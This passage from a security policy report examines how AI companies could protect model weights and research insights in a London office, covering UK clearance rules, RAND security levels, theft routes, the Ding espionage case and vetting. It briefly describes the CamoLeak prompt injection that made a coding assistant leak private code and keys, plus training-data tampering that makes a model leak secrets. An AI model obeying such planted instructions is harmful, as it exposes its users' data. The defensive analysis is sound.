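Britain accepts such assurances under agreements with other governments. The UK government's *DSPCR Chapter 12*, procurement guidance that officials stopped maintaining in February 2025, explains how this has worked. If Britain has a general security agreement with a country, a British buyer can rely on a clearance granted by that country's authority. If the site has no clearance, British officials cannot grant one themselves, but they can ask their counterparts to start the process.

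Even below SECRET, a British supplier needs F1686 approval to send OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE work overseas, whereas for the same work inside Britain it only has to consult the project team. These rules cover only the ministry's classified material, so a researcher in King's Cross needs no approval from the ministry to log in to the parent's ordinary commercial weights in Indiana.

### Three ways round the obstacle

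The government could give Example AI classified work, agree voluntary controls with it, or ask Parliament for new powers.

| Route | Could it cover the company's own weights? | What happens if the company breaks the terms? | Could the public know about it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified contract | Only a version made under the contract | Financial penalties, loss of the contract or clearance, possible prosecution | No |
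| Voluntary use of the same controls | Yes, if the company agrees | The government can withdraw its cooperation | Yes, if both sides agree |
| New legislation | Yes, if Parliament includes them | Whatever penalties Parliament sets | Yes |

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, RAND researchers Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared similar choices for the United States. They interviewed experts and studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They rated compulsory government standards highest for security and likely company compliance, but also as the most burdensome for industry. They rated voluntary collaboration lowest for security and compliance, but least burdensome. Conditions attached to government purchases were in the middle on all three. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, but they make sense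 because a company can decline a contract or leave a voluntary scheme more easily than it can opt out of a law.

#### A classified contract

Under the present rules, an office can get FSC itself only through a contract. For example, the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, might want to test whether Example AI's model could help someone make a chemical weapon. If the tests used SECRET reference material and had to take place in King's Cross, a department could sponsor the office. Dstl, the defence ministry's research laboratory, already sponsors the specific sites where its suppliers will do the work.

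The sponsor would list the classified parts of the job in a "security aspects letter". According to the Ministry of Defence's *Security Aspects Letters and Contractual Security Conditions* (2026), a supplier's security duties take legal effect only when the contracting authority has given written notice of them. The letter for Example AI would probably cover the reference material, the test questions and some of the results, but probably not the model. The ministry's standard conditions for OFFICIAL material, which go into every contract, leave a supplier free to use documents it produced outside the contract.

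An adapted model could be different. The Ministry of Defence gives the example of a radio transmitter that is not classified in itself but operates on a SECRET frequency. Once assembled, the complete set is SECRET. By the same reasoning, if Example AI retrained a copy of its model on SECRET reports, the new weights would probably be SECRET too. They would also belong to the government, because the company produced them under contract. FSC would then protect those weights, but no others, and Example AI would need suitable chips in a cleared building to run the adapted model. The original weights would stay in Indiana as ordinary company property.

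A contract is legally binding, and serious lapses can lead to prosecution. But officials cannot invent one just to get inspectors into the building, because the policy requires a "legitimate reason" for the company to hold classified assets on its premises.

The government could attach broader conditions to what it buys. Mitch and colleagues describe a scheme in which American agencies would authorise AI developers for federal use if they adopted specified security practices and passed regular audits by outside assessors. A British version could cover the commercial weights wherever they were held, because the government would be setting terms for a purchase. It would be separate from FSC and would bind only companies that wanted the government's business. All three laboratories sell to large organisations, so the prospect of government business might be enough to interest them.

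#### Voluntary use of the same controls

The Ministry of Defence notes that the baseline controls can also protect a supplier's "own assets, technology and expertise", so Example AI could apply them without having a sponsor or holding any secret papers. The controls could cover all three floors, the researchers' laptops and the logins that give access to the weights, and its parent could agree to matching controls in Indiana. This is the quickest of the three routes for protecting what a thief would want.

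But the company would lack some of what a cleared supplier gets. ISAC shares detailed guidance with cleared suppliers through a restricted website. National security vetting also needs a sponsor, so Example AI could run its own background checks but could not get staff vetted just by asking. The government would have to help. Mitch and colleagues propose similar help in the United States, giving AI developers more access to government vetting and to government teams that test security by trying to break in.

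The British government could build on existing relationships. Its *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026) describes a research programme, involving the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre, to develop ways of protecting model weights. In January the government asked AI companies and others for their views, and it plans technical pilots. The programme gives officials and companies a reason to discuss weight security in detail, though it offers no accreditation and the request for views was not an invitation to bid for work. The *Memorandum of understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* also commits the company to closer technical exchange with the AI Security Institute, including on emerging security risks.

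Enforcement is the weak point, because a company under commercial pressure could drop an expensive control and the government could do little except complain or end the cooperation. A written agreement would help if it named the controls, let government inspectors visit and allowed them to publish whether the company had complied. They could publish this because the office would not hold FSC, and the company would have to avoid suggesting that the office did.

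#### New legislation

Parliament could make security compulsory, remove the need for a contract, and define the protected asset as the weights themselves, whoever owned them. If the law required every leading AI company to have its London office accredited, it would also largely end the secrecy, since anyone could read the law and work out which offices it covered.

The government is considering wider powers over AI, though for other reasons. In *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 12 October 2026), ministers promised to explore strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Their stated aim was to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities from AI risks, including systems that escape human control.

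Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that the government tabled an amendment to the bill soon afterwards that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refused. A developer could come under the law as a "critical supplier" if, for example, an energy company used its model. In this opinion piece, Smith objects to the plan, partly because regulation may delay British access to new models, and cites research that found companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States.

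Inspectors with these powers could perhaps examine how a company guards its weights, but ministers have given other purposes for them. The powers would also be difficult to enforce abroad. Britain could penalise Example AI in London, but its inspectors would need American cooperation to enter a building in Indiana.

There appears to be no published proposal to apply FSC, or List X before it, to AI companies. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the review of AI law that Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety. They include the lack of legal powers to get access to models and the need for controls on how companies train models and use them internally. None concerns the theft of weights or the security of the buildings where AI companies work.

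## Listing what could be stolen through a London office

A thief who got into an AI company's London office would probably not find the weights of its leading models there. Other things in the office are valuable in themselves, and some could be used to gain access to the weights. An assessor needs a list of these assets before deciding which rooms, people and connections to protect.

### What is in the office and what staff can reach from it

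Suppose Example AI has 60 researchers in King's Cross who use its parent's cluster in Indiana. One of them is trying to improve the model's chemistry skills. She unlocks her laptop, which holds her credentials: the passwords, encryption keys and browser cookies that prove her identity to other computers. She downloads part of the company's source code, changes the training program and opens a session on the cluster, a connection that the machines in Indiana treat as hers until it closes. When the results come back, she pastes the charts into a shared document and discusses them with a colleague over lunch.

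The table lists what a thief might want from her working day. The companies do not publish these details, so the entries are assumptions about how such an office works. An assessor would have to check each one.

| Asset | In the office, reachable from it, or neither | What a thief would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic insights | In the office: in people's heads, on screens and in documents | Methods that could improve every later model |
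| Source code | Partly in the office, on laptops; the rest is reachable | Working versions of the methods, and software flaws to exploit |
| Experiment results | Reachable, with charts and summaries in the office | Knowledge of which ideas worked and which failed |
| Login credentials | In the office, and in the bags of staff who take laptops home | Whatever the employee is allowed to do, until someone cancels them |
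| Live sessions on the cluster | Reachable while an employee has one open | The same powers, with the login checks already passed |
| Checkpoints on local machines | Neither, unless someone has made a copy | A working model, perhaps an unfinished one |
| Weights in the American cluster | Reachable, as far as the employee's permissions go | The model itself, if the permissions allow copying |
| Backups, and copies that serve customers | Neither, for most staff | The model itself |

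A logged-in session can be more useful to a thief than a password. The company may ask for a second proof of identity at login, but a thief who takes over the researcher's laptop after login can act as the researcher immediately.

Staff may be able to see more than their permissions allow. An AI coding assistant that can read a company's whole codebase may suggest secret code to someone who isn't allowed to open the file. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a flaw called CamoLeak, which researchers demonstrated in the assistant GitHub Copilot Chat in 2025. An attacker could plant instructions for the assistant to follow and extract source code and access keys from other people's private projects. The assessor's list should therefore include everything such an assistant can read.

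### Copies of weights on local machines

A copy of the weights on a London laptop would put the company's most valuable asset inside the building. In a conference talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected companies to scale this back. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force and deals with AI companies directly, but she gave no names or numbers, and practice may have changed since.

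RAND's SL2 benchmark already requires companies to keep weights only on servers. If OpenAI and Anthropic are at or near SL3, as press reports suggest, neither should have any local copies. But copies could still exist despite the rule. RAND warns of checkpoints left over from training, and of copies that a researcher meant to delete and the security team never knew about.

In 2017 an employee of Heathrow Airport dropped an unencrypted USB stick in the street. According to RAND, it held details of security patrols, the locations of cameras and plans for protecting the Queen. A stray copy of a small research model could also fit on a stick, though a frontier model of several terabytes would need a larger drive. An assessor would do better to have the company search its London machines for weight files than to rely on its written policy.

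### Why nobody can lock insights in one place

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published RAND's report on algorithmic insights on 20 July 2026. It applies the method of the 2024 weights report to the know-how behind the models. The researchers consulted 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten in their own time. The experts judged whether each class of attacker could use each route of theft, and the researchers combined this small group's opinions into scores from 1 to 5.

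Staff can use a model without reading its weights, but they have to know an insight to use it. A thief may be able to get a training recipe, for example, by copying code, stealing an internal document or getting one of the developers to describe it.

Some insights are harder to steal than others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list four properties that make the difference:

- how large and complex the insight is
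- how many people need it for their work
- where it exists, such as in code, on slides or in someone's memory
- whether outsiders can work it out from the way the product behaves.

A complete training system may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which would be difficult to steal unnoticed, while a useful tuning trick may take a few sentences to explain. The researchers found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend, so a company cannot assume that its most important secrets are the hardest to steal.

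Moving servers would therefore not remove the risk for a London office. Example AI's parent can keep the weights in Indiana without much inconvenience to the researchers in King's Cross, but they could not do their jobs without access to the insights.

### The 44 routes to insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes by which a thief could obtain insights, in the same nine categories that RAND used for weights. They describe six as new:

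- watching or listening from outside the building
- watching or listening from inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- drawing secrets out of an employee in conversation
- obtaining secrets from former employees
- tampering with training data so that a model later leaks secrets.

The first five need no access to a data centre. Most of them would be of little use to someone trying to copy terabytes of weights, but a glimpse of a screen may be enough to steal an insight.

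The researchers say that the other 38 routes come from the weights report. That report also listed 38, but eight of them, including password guessing, are missing from the new table. Eight routes that were not separate entries in 2024, including seduction and leaks through coding assistants, appear in the new table without being marked as new. An assessor should therefore use both lists.

The experts were most worried about human intelligence, meaning attempts to get secrets from people. They also thought even amateurs could exploit exposed credentials, badly configured systems and former employees. Many of these routes need little skill because they rely on mistakes by the company. Some also lie outside any office, because researchers work at home, travel and talk to rivals at conferences. Accrediting a building in King's Cross would not stop someone reading a researcher's laptop screen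 on a train.

The experts agreed less about physical protection. Some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms and shielding against stray electronic signals were worth the money, while those from the intelligence community mostly thought them essential against states. Anyone deciding whether to accredit an office faces the same question, and the workshop was too small to settle it.

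### How the levels for insights differ from those for weights

The insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, assume the same five types of attacker as SL1 to SL5, but their controls have to cover more of the company's work. For weights, RAND could examine settings such as training and customer service separately. Insights appear in all of these settings, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues focus on dividing up the information itself.

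At ISL2, teams informally limit sensitive research to people who need it. At ISL3, the company sets up named compartments and keeps a list of who may enter each one. At ISL4, encryption separates the compartments. At ISL5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

The upper levels would be hard on researchers. ISL4 limits international travel and requires staff to report relationships, and ISL5 bans remote work on the protected insights and may involve on-site living quarters. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more for insights than for weights. This is plausible because a company can put software between its staff and the weights, but not between two colleagues who are talking.

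Each insight level includes the measures for weights at the same level, so a company cannot reach a higher level for its insights than for its weights. If an accreditation required "level 4" without naming the asset, the company and the inspectors could interpret the requirement differently.

### Which routes to the weights run through an office

RAND groups its 38 routes to the weights into nine categories by the thief's method or target. The table below sorts those categories by place. A category is marked "Office" if at least one of its routes could bring a thief closer to the American weights through London staff, rooms or devices. This follows RAND's own test, which counts an attack as successful if it directly helps the thief towards the weights, even if the theft needs further steps.

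| RAND's category | Routes to weights (2024) | Routes to insights (2026) | Where a theft of weights could run | Reason or doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 3 | Office | Malicious software on a laptop can use its connection |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | 3 | Office | Staff in London hold logins |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | 2 | Data centre | Doubtful: a supplier's product may contain the flaw |
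| Bypassing the access control system | 3 | 2 | Office | Doubtful: depends partly on stray copies in London |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | 5 | Data centre | Doubtful: some need only a customer account |
| Non-trivial access to data or networks, such as bugging | 3 | 9 | Office | Likely to yield passwords and keys, not weights |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | 9 | Office | Doubtful: some routes make sense only where the weights are |
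| Supply chain attacks | 3 | 4 | Suppliers | Begin with another company's product or staff |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 7 | Office | Thieves can bribe or threaten staff in London |

Under this sorting, six of the nine categories, containing 26 of the 38 routes, can run through an office. The count is generous because it includes every route in those categories, even any that could not run through an office.

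Physical access is the hardest category to assign to either the London office or the data centre. RAND describes attackers who posed as overnight cleaners at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London and fitted computers with keyloggers, which record what people type, to try to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. The same method could capture a researcher's password. But if the weights were in Indiana, a thief would have little reason to storm the King's Cross office, seize it with soldiers or break open its hardware. Moving those three routes to the data centre leaves 23 through London. Another route, reaching a network with no outside connection, applies only if the company has isolated its weights in that way. Moving it too leaves 22.

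Two of the AI-specific routes do not fit well under any of the three places. In model extraction, a thief works out some of the weights from the model's answers. In distillation, the thief trains a copycat model on those answers. A thief can do both from anywhere with an ordinary customer account. They are listed under "data centre" because the company can limit the answers there. An office login could still help, since, as RAND points out, a thief with an employee's credentials might reset the limit on a customer's requests.

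An attack on the access control system could also come through a London office. For example, a thief might use a London laptop to exploit a flaw in the company's own login software. If the maker of a security product has planted a back door in it, the attack comes through the supplier instead.

One physical route involves London staff travelling away from the office. RAND notes that states often get access to devices at airports, sometimes under the guise of a security inspection, and that capable attackers can get access to laptops left in hotel rooms. A researcher who flies between London and San Francisco is exposed to both risks.

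The number of routes does not measure risk. RAND judged eight of the 38 likely infeasible for anyone below the level of leading state groups, while phishing emails are within the abilities of amateurs. An office route will also usually yield a login rather than the weights, so the thief would have to combine it with another step. The sorting is most useful as an inspection checklist, because it shows where a London control could interrupt a theft.

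### Linwei Ding and other documented cases

Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer living in California, stole AI secrets without visiting a data centre. He took more than 2,000 pages of confidential information from Google's network between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a network card that speeds up communication between machines. The department's account does not mention model weights.

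The Hacker News (2026) reports that prosecutors alleged Ding copied material from Google's files into Apple Notes on his company laptop and turned the notes into PDFs. He then uploaded the files to his personal Google Cloud account. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded them to his own computer. While still at Google, he had discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and had begun setting up another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

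The first indictment, in March 2024, charged Ding with four counts of trade secret theft, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. By the time of the trial, he faced seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The defence argued that the documents were not legally trade secrets, and that prosecutors and Google were turning workplace rules into crimes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). In January 2026, the jury deliberated for three hours and convicted him on all 14 counts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

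In August the judge threw out the seven espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, but he upheld the theft convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Each remaining count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a year less a day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026).

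Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the American government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

An employee in London with a similar laptop and similar permissions could have done the same. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in a ruling, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, yet Ding kept copying for about eleven months. Locked doors and guards would have made little difference, because he was entitled to be in the building. Facility security clearance covers staff vetting and computers, but only for the government's classified work, and the Google documents were not part of that work.

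The Anthropic contractors who misused an access key in 2026 also began with legitimate access, though they used models without copying any weights. RAND counts two leaks of weights, from Meta in 2023 and from Mistral in or around January 2024. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak there.

In RAND's older examples from large technology companies, outsiders used employees' logins. In Operation Aurora, reported in 2010, attackers used targeted phishing to get at the trade secrets of Google and other American companies. Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers, stole source code from Microsoft in 2022 and obtained sensitive information from the chip company Nvidia. The group tricked staff with tailored messages and took over their phone numbers.

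A company can also expose the material by accident. In 2023 Microsoft made 38 terabytes of confidential data public through an access token that gave wider permissions than intended. The data included backups of employees' computers, passwords, keys and more than 30,000 internal messages.

These cases show that the routes work, but not how often thieves use each one or whether they prefer insights to weights. Public cases over-represent careless insiders, whom companies can catch and prosecutors can convict, and under-represent intelligence services, which try not to be noticed. They also come mostly from the United States, so the lack of a London case here is not evidence that London offices are safer. An assessor should also search civil court records, because a dispute between a company and a departing employee may never reach a prosecutor.

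### Whether insights or a finished model are the greater prize

RAND calls weights the "crown jewels" of an AI company. They combine the results of its computing power, data and methods. The company's methods are the other target, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the methods used to create them.

But a stolen model goes out of date when its developer trains a better one, and a stolen method can stay useful for longer. For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some insights more strategically valuable than any single model. Thiergart adds that stolen algorithmic secrets could help an attacker plan better-informed sabotage.

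Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of what good methods can do, though not of theft. Its models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the computing power and budget. The example also shows that methods alone have limits, since DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million left out earlier research and experiments, and analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

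Insights can lose their value too, sometimes within weeks, if another company makes the same discovery. A thief who lacks the means to use a training recipe could still sell it. Techniques for improving a model after its main training are easier to exploit, because a small team can cheaply apply some of them to a model that anyone can download.

What is most worth stealing therefore depends on the thief. A criminal or terrorist group without its own computing cluster would usually gain more from a finished model. A state whose companies already train large models might gain more from a steady supply of insights, especially if it could keep a source inside the targeted company for years.

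For a London office, how easily a thief can get each asset matters as much as its value. The insights are already in King's Cross, where a conversation or a photograph of a screen may be enough to steal them. To reach the weights, a thief would also have to get past whatever controls the company has set in America. Even an assessor who considers the weights more valuable should therefore put insights first when inspecting the rooms and staff, and weights first when inspecting the connection to the cluster.

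## Securing the rooms and the people in London

Suppose Example AI grows to fill a London building with 800 people, 60 of whom need direct access to its most sensitive systems. It has to choose how much of the building to secure, who may enter the secured part, and what staff may discuss or display outside it. For its own research, it could adopt the FSC rules voluntarily, or borrow from the SL5 Standard and RAND's insight security levels (ISLs).

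### How much of the building to secure

If the company secures the whole building, researchers can talk freely anywhere inside, and guards need to watch only the outer doors. An outsider would find it harder to walk in and plant a microphone or photograph a screen. But 740 people who do not need the secrets would still be within earshot of them, and every customer, job candidate and cleaner would have to go through the same checks.

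Securing one floor puts a locked door between the researchers and most of their colleagues. Securing a few rooms is cheapest, but the researchers then can't discuss their work outside those rooms.

The rooms also need protection from eavesdroppers who never enter them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a hand-held directional microphone with an effective range of 150 metres. They also note that in 2018 security researchers found flaws in touch panels common in hotels and conference rooms that an attacker could have used to spy on meetings. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the American embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal containing a listening device, which the Americans did not find until 1952. An assessor should therefore check the meeting-room equipment and any gifts displayed on the walls, as well as the locks.

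At ISL3, the company checks what people outside can see through the windows and fits blinds or privacy film. At ISL4, it holds its most sensitive discussions in soundproof rooms, masks sound at the windows, removes Wi-Fi and shields some rooms so that radio signals cannot get out.

The SL5 Standard is stricter because it applies the same facility rules to offices and data centres. Thiergart and colleagues require any system with a network path to protected information to be in a "Red Zone". The protected network can include distant offices, and they mention San Francisco as an example. A researcher in King's Cross who only sends jobs to Indiana would therefore need a room built to the same rules as the building that houses the cluster. A Red Zone has:

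- walls, floor and ceiling that form a continuous, soundproofed enclosure
- no windows, unless safety rules require them, in which case they must be shielded and must not open
- shielding against radio emissions and a specially conditioned power supply, because both radio signals and power use can reveal what a computer is doing
- only wired equipment, with no wireless devices
- intrusion alarms that bring a response within five minutes, or within 15 if staff lock everything away before leaving.

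The rest of the building can be a "Black Zone", with no network path to protected information. Example AI could therefore keep its windows on most floors.

Thiergart and colleagues want companies to design the shielding into the building from the start as far as possible, so a company should decide on it before fitting out a new office. OpenAI may still have time, since its permanent London office opens in 2027.

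They also let a company choose which facility rules to apply, depending on whether it wants to protect only weights and encryption keys or algorithmic secrets as well. Since algorithmic secrets are the closer target in London, Example AI should pay for soundproofing before radio shielding.

### Who may enter

Under the FSC rules, visitors can see classified material only if they need to know about it, hold the right clearance and have prior approval. If a company uses only part of its premises for classified work, the Ministry of Defence requires it to keep other visitors in the unclassified part. Example AI could show its products to a customer on the ground floor without telling the government. To bring a journalist into the suite where researchers handled classified material, it would need approval from both the contracting authority and ISAC.

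The company cannot turn away fire, tax, or health and safety inspectors, who have a legal right to enter. The ministry suggests escorting them and covering or locking away classified material. If an inspector wants to take photographs that might reveal secrets, the company has to arrange secure processing and check the pictures before anyone distributes them.

Visits from colleagues in California might be harder to manage than inspections. Overseas visitors need the contracting authority's approval before they see any classified material, and they normally arrange the visit through their embassy in London. This would be inconvenient for a company whose researchers regularly fly in from San Francisco for a week of joint work. The rule would not apply to Example AI's own commercial research, and the company could write a quicker procedure for that.

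The stricter SL5 Standard requires staff to enter a Red Zone through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors that stops one person from following another in. It also requires two authorised people to be present at all times. This makes it difficult for one employee to photograph screens at night or fit a device to a computer, although two working together could still do it.

If researchers wanted to use the suite at any hour, keeping two people there would take 336 staff hours a week, or about nine full-time jobs. Closing it at night would be cheaper, but a researcher could not then go in at 2 a.m. to fix a failed training run.

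Thiergart and colleagues divide staff into five sensitivity levels, and only those at the highest may enter a Red Zone without an escort. Staff at the second-highest level need continuous supervision by someone at the highest. Example AI would therefore have to put all 60 people through the most demanding checks, or have a smaller group continuously supervise the others. A research team would probably not keep up that supervision for long.

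At ISL5, the company may have to choose between British and American staff. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would limit the most sensitive insights to people cleared by a single country (for example, cleared Americans), with no routine sharing with foreign staff. The parent company would exclude most British researchers in London from work on those insights if it chose the American system, or their colleagues in California if it chose the British one. Either choice would end much of the joint work for which the company opened a London office.

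### What vetting can detect

Vetting can reveal a false employment history, a criminal record or debts that might make someone easier to bribe. Vetting is much less useful against a person who has nothing to hide yet. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the American spies Robert Hanssen, who wanted money, and Ana Montes, who acted on her political views. Both worked for government agencies that had vetted them. A foreign state can also train its own people and help them become strong candidates before they apply, so their records may look excellent.

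Private companies have less information for vetting staff than governments do. Under the SL5 Standard, all staff fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the American government's, and the company interviews references for those in the two highest levels. Thiergart and colleagues accept that private checks are "inherently limited" and that companies may need government help to stop the most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet settled how to screen people who are not American citizens or who work in offices abroad, a group that includes most of the staff in a London office.

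British national security vetting would fill some of this gap for staff who need it for classified work. The UK government's *Industry Personnel Security Assurance (IPSA)* (2021) sets out what a company must do before it can sponsor its own employees for vetting. Every company with FSC must meet these rules, and must normally have at least 20 vetted people or expect to have them within three years. Example AI's suite of 60 would meet this minimum, but a company that wanted to clear a single room for a dozen researchers would have to raise the shortfall with ISAC early.

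The company also has to keep checking on people after they pass vetting, which the UK government calls "aftercare". Staff report changes in their personal circumstances, managers fill in security appraisals, and the company keeps a register of who holds vetting and why they need it. It must also write down which behaviour it will monitor, how it will use the information and what it will do if someone behaves suspiciously. ISAC reviews the company each year and asks for fuller evidence every three years.

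### What monitoring can detect

Monitoring is better than vetting at finding a person who changes after joining. Software can learn what each employee normally does and raise an alert if someone suddenly opens hundreds of files from another team. At ISL4, the company also compares building-entry records, travel and communications. It requires people with powerful permissions to take holidays, because a colleague who covers for them may notice something wrong. It can give different teams slightly different versions of a secret document, so that a leaked copy shows which team it came from.

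Each of these methods can miss a leak. Monitoring file access may flag a researcher who reads many files before a deadline, yet miss a patient thief who copies only the files their job requires. The planted documents help only after a leak, and only if the company sees the leaked copy. Office software also can't record what staff say outside the office.

The monitoring also has a drawback. Thiergart and colleagues recommend involving lawyers and human resources staff as well as security staff, partly because personnel records can reveal early warning signs such as disputes with colleagues. Employees may reasonably object to a security team reading about their disputes, and if good researchers leave over it, they take their knowledge with them.

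### Advice for companies without a government contract

Example AI can improve all this without a sponsor. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) is the government's technical authority on physical and personnel security. *Resources for Start-ups & Investors*, from the government's National Security Strategic Investment Fund (NSSIF), lists insider threats and intellectual property protection among the subjects on which NPSA gives guidance. NPSA's *Secure Innovation* (2023), a booklet for emerging technology companies, warns that people seeking commercial, technological or military advantage have targeted British businesses.

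The personnel rules for cleared companies follow a model that NPSA's predecessor developed. The model covers leadership, insider risk assessment, screening before vetting, care of staff after vetting, monitoring, discipline, and training. None of these requires a classified contract, so the model would be a reasonable starting plan for Example AI's 60 researchers.

On the web page for NPSA's *Secure Innovation* campaign, NPSA and the National Cyber Security Centre also announce a government scheme to part-fund security reviews for up to 500 early-stage technology organisations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are far too large to qualify, but a small British supplier with access to their offices or code might.

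Companies can normally ignore this advice, but ministers can make similar measures compulsory when they review an investment on national security grounds. The Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, analysed the resulting orders in *Securing Innovation in an Epoch of Geopolitical Competition*. It found that the government increasingly demands changes to security instead of blocking deals, with an emphasis on governance, personnel security and vetting. An investment in a London AI company could therefore let ministers set rules for its staff, but they would have to wait for a deal.

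### What staff may discuss or display outside

The Ministry of Defence rarely permits anyone to work on SECRET material away from the site, and ISAC's security adviser has to agree in writing first. For OFFICIAL material, the company's own security controller can approve home working if the right safeguards are in place. Example AI could copy this division and allow staff to answer email at home but not to read training recipes outside the office. This would make it harder for a burglar, a flatmate or a stranger looking over a researcher's shoulder on a train to see the recipes. It would also make the job less attractive to people who can work from home at another laboratory.

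The FSC rules for classified meetings would be easier to adopt. The organiser puts one person in charge of security, confirms that everyone on the list may attend, and checks that nobody can see or hear into the room. The chair explains any special rules, such as switching off phones. During breaks, someone locks the papers away or guards the room. A research team could follow the same steps when discussing an unpublished method, though this would take a few minutes and make the discussion somewhat less spontaneous.

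RAND's upper levels would change much more of an ordinary research day.

| Research practice | ISL3 | ISL4 | ISL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and whiteboards | Staff leave nothing sensitive unattended | Guards or scanners check people leaving secure areas | As ISL4 |
| Personal phones | No use for AI research | Staff leave them outside secure areas | As ISL4 |
| Talking about work | Named groups control what they share with others | Soundproof rooms for the most sensitive subjects | Only in approved secure areas |
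| Working elsewhere | Only on devices the company manages | Only from approved, fixed office locations | None |
| AI coding assistants | No specific ban | No outside cloud assistants | As ISL4 |
| Papers and social media | No specific review | The company reviews anything that may touch on secrets | As ISL4 |
| Travel | No specific limit | Restrictions and advance approval | The company may forbid some trips |

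ISL3 already changes how colleagues help each other. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine a researcher who chooses training data and wants to know how a secret training recipe responds to different kinds of data. In a company with no controls, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At ISL3, someone allowed to see the recipe writes her a summary of the effects and sends it through a logged channel. A thief who takes over her account gets much less, but the researcher may miss a mistake in the recipe that she would have noticed by reading it.

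Under ISL4, a researcher could not take her phone to her desk. The company might also delay her conference paper or refuse to let her travel to present it, which would affect her career. The ban on outside coding assistants would hurt less at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which can run their own, than at a small company, which might have no good replacement.

### Why memory escapes the controls

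A guard at the exit can find a drive or a printout, but not a training recipe that a researcher remembers. She may reveal it unintentionally if a stranger at a conference asks her a series of individually harmless questions and pieces the answers together later. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that researchers are used to open discussion and may not know which details are secret.

People who leave for another laboratory are harder still to deal with. They are entitled to use their general skills, and they may honestly fail to recognise that a particular trick belongs to their old employer. The company cannot make them forget what they know, but it can remind them of their obligations at an exit interview, hold them to a confidentiality agreement, and sue if it finds out about a leak.

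The company can only limit how much each person learns in the first place. If a researcher knows one part of the training method, a rival who hires or bribes her gets only that part. Dividing knowledge this way therefore protects insights better than any door, but it also limits the broad understanding that helps people invent new methods.

### Clearing 800 people or one suite

Example AI could apply security controls to the whole building and all 800 people, or build one secure suite for the 60 who need direct access. The table compares the two options, using the size of Anthropic's new London office and the SL5 Standard's screening intervals, which are 13 months for the highest level and 18 months for the lowest.

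| | Clear everyone | Clear one suite |
|---|---|---|
| Space to secure | 158,000 square feet | About 12,000 square feet |
| Repeat checks at the highest level | About 14 people a week | About one person a week |
| Repeat checks at the lowest level | None | Nine or ten people a week |
| National security vetting | Most staff would have no genuine need for it | The 60 could qualify through classified work |
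| Visitors who need checks or escorts | Everyone who enters the building | Everyone who enters the suite |
| Where researchers can talk | Anywhere in the building | Inside the suite |
| Main weakness | Hundreds of people can overhear secrets they do not need | Sensitive work may move outside the suite |

The suite is a better choice than clearing everyone, which costs far more and gives a foreign agent 800 possible recruits who can all walk past the researchers' desks. Clearing everyone may also be impossible under British rules, because a company can sponsor people for national security vetting only if they have a genuine need. It would make sense only if nearly everyone worked on the secrets, as they might in a small research office with no sales team.

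The number of people in the suite will probably rise above 60, because security staff, the engineers who repair the computers and some managers also have to go in. The company also needs to count everyone who knows its most valuable insights, which is a different list from the people who can log in to its systems. A product manager who sits outside the suite may have no access to the cluster but know which training method improved the latest model, and the suite's door does not protect that knowledge.

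The suite should have its own kitchen and more meeting rooms than seem necessary. At 12,000 square feet, it would give each person as much space as the rest of the building does, but the 60 people in it could no longer borrow a room on another floor.

### Signs that the boundary is failing

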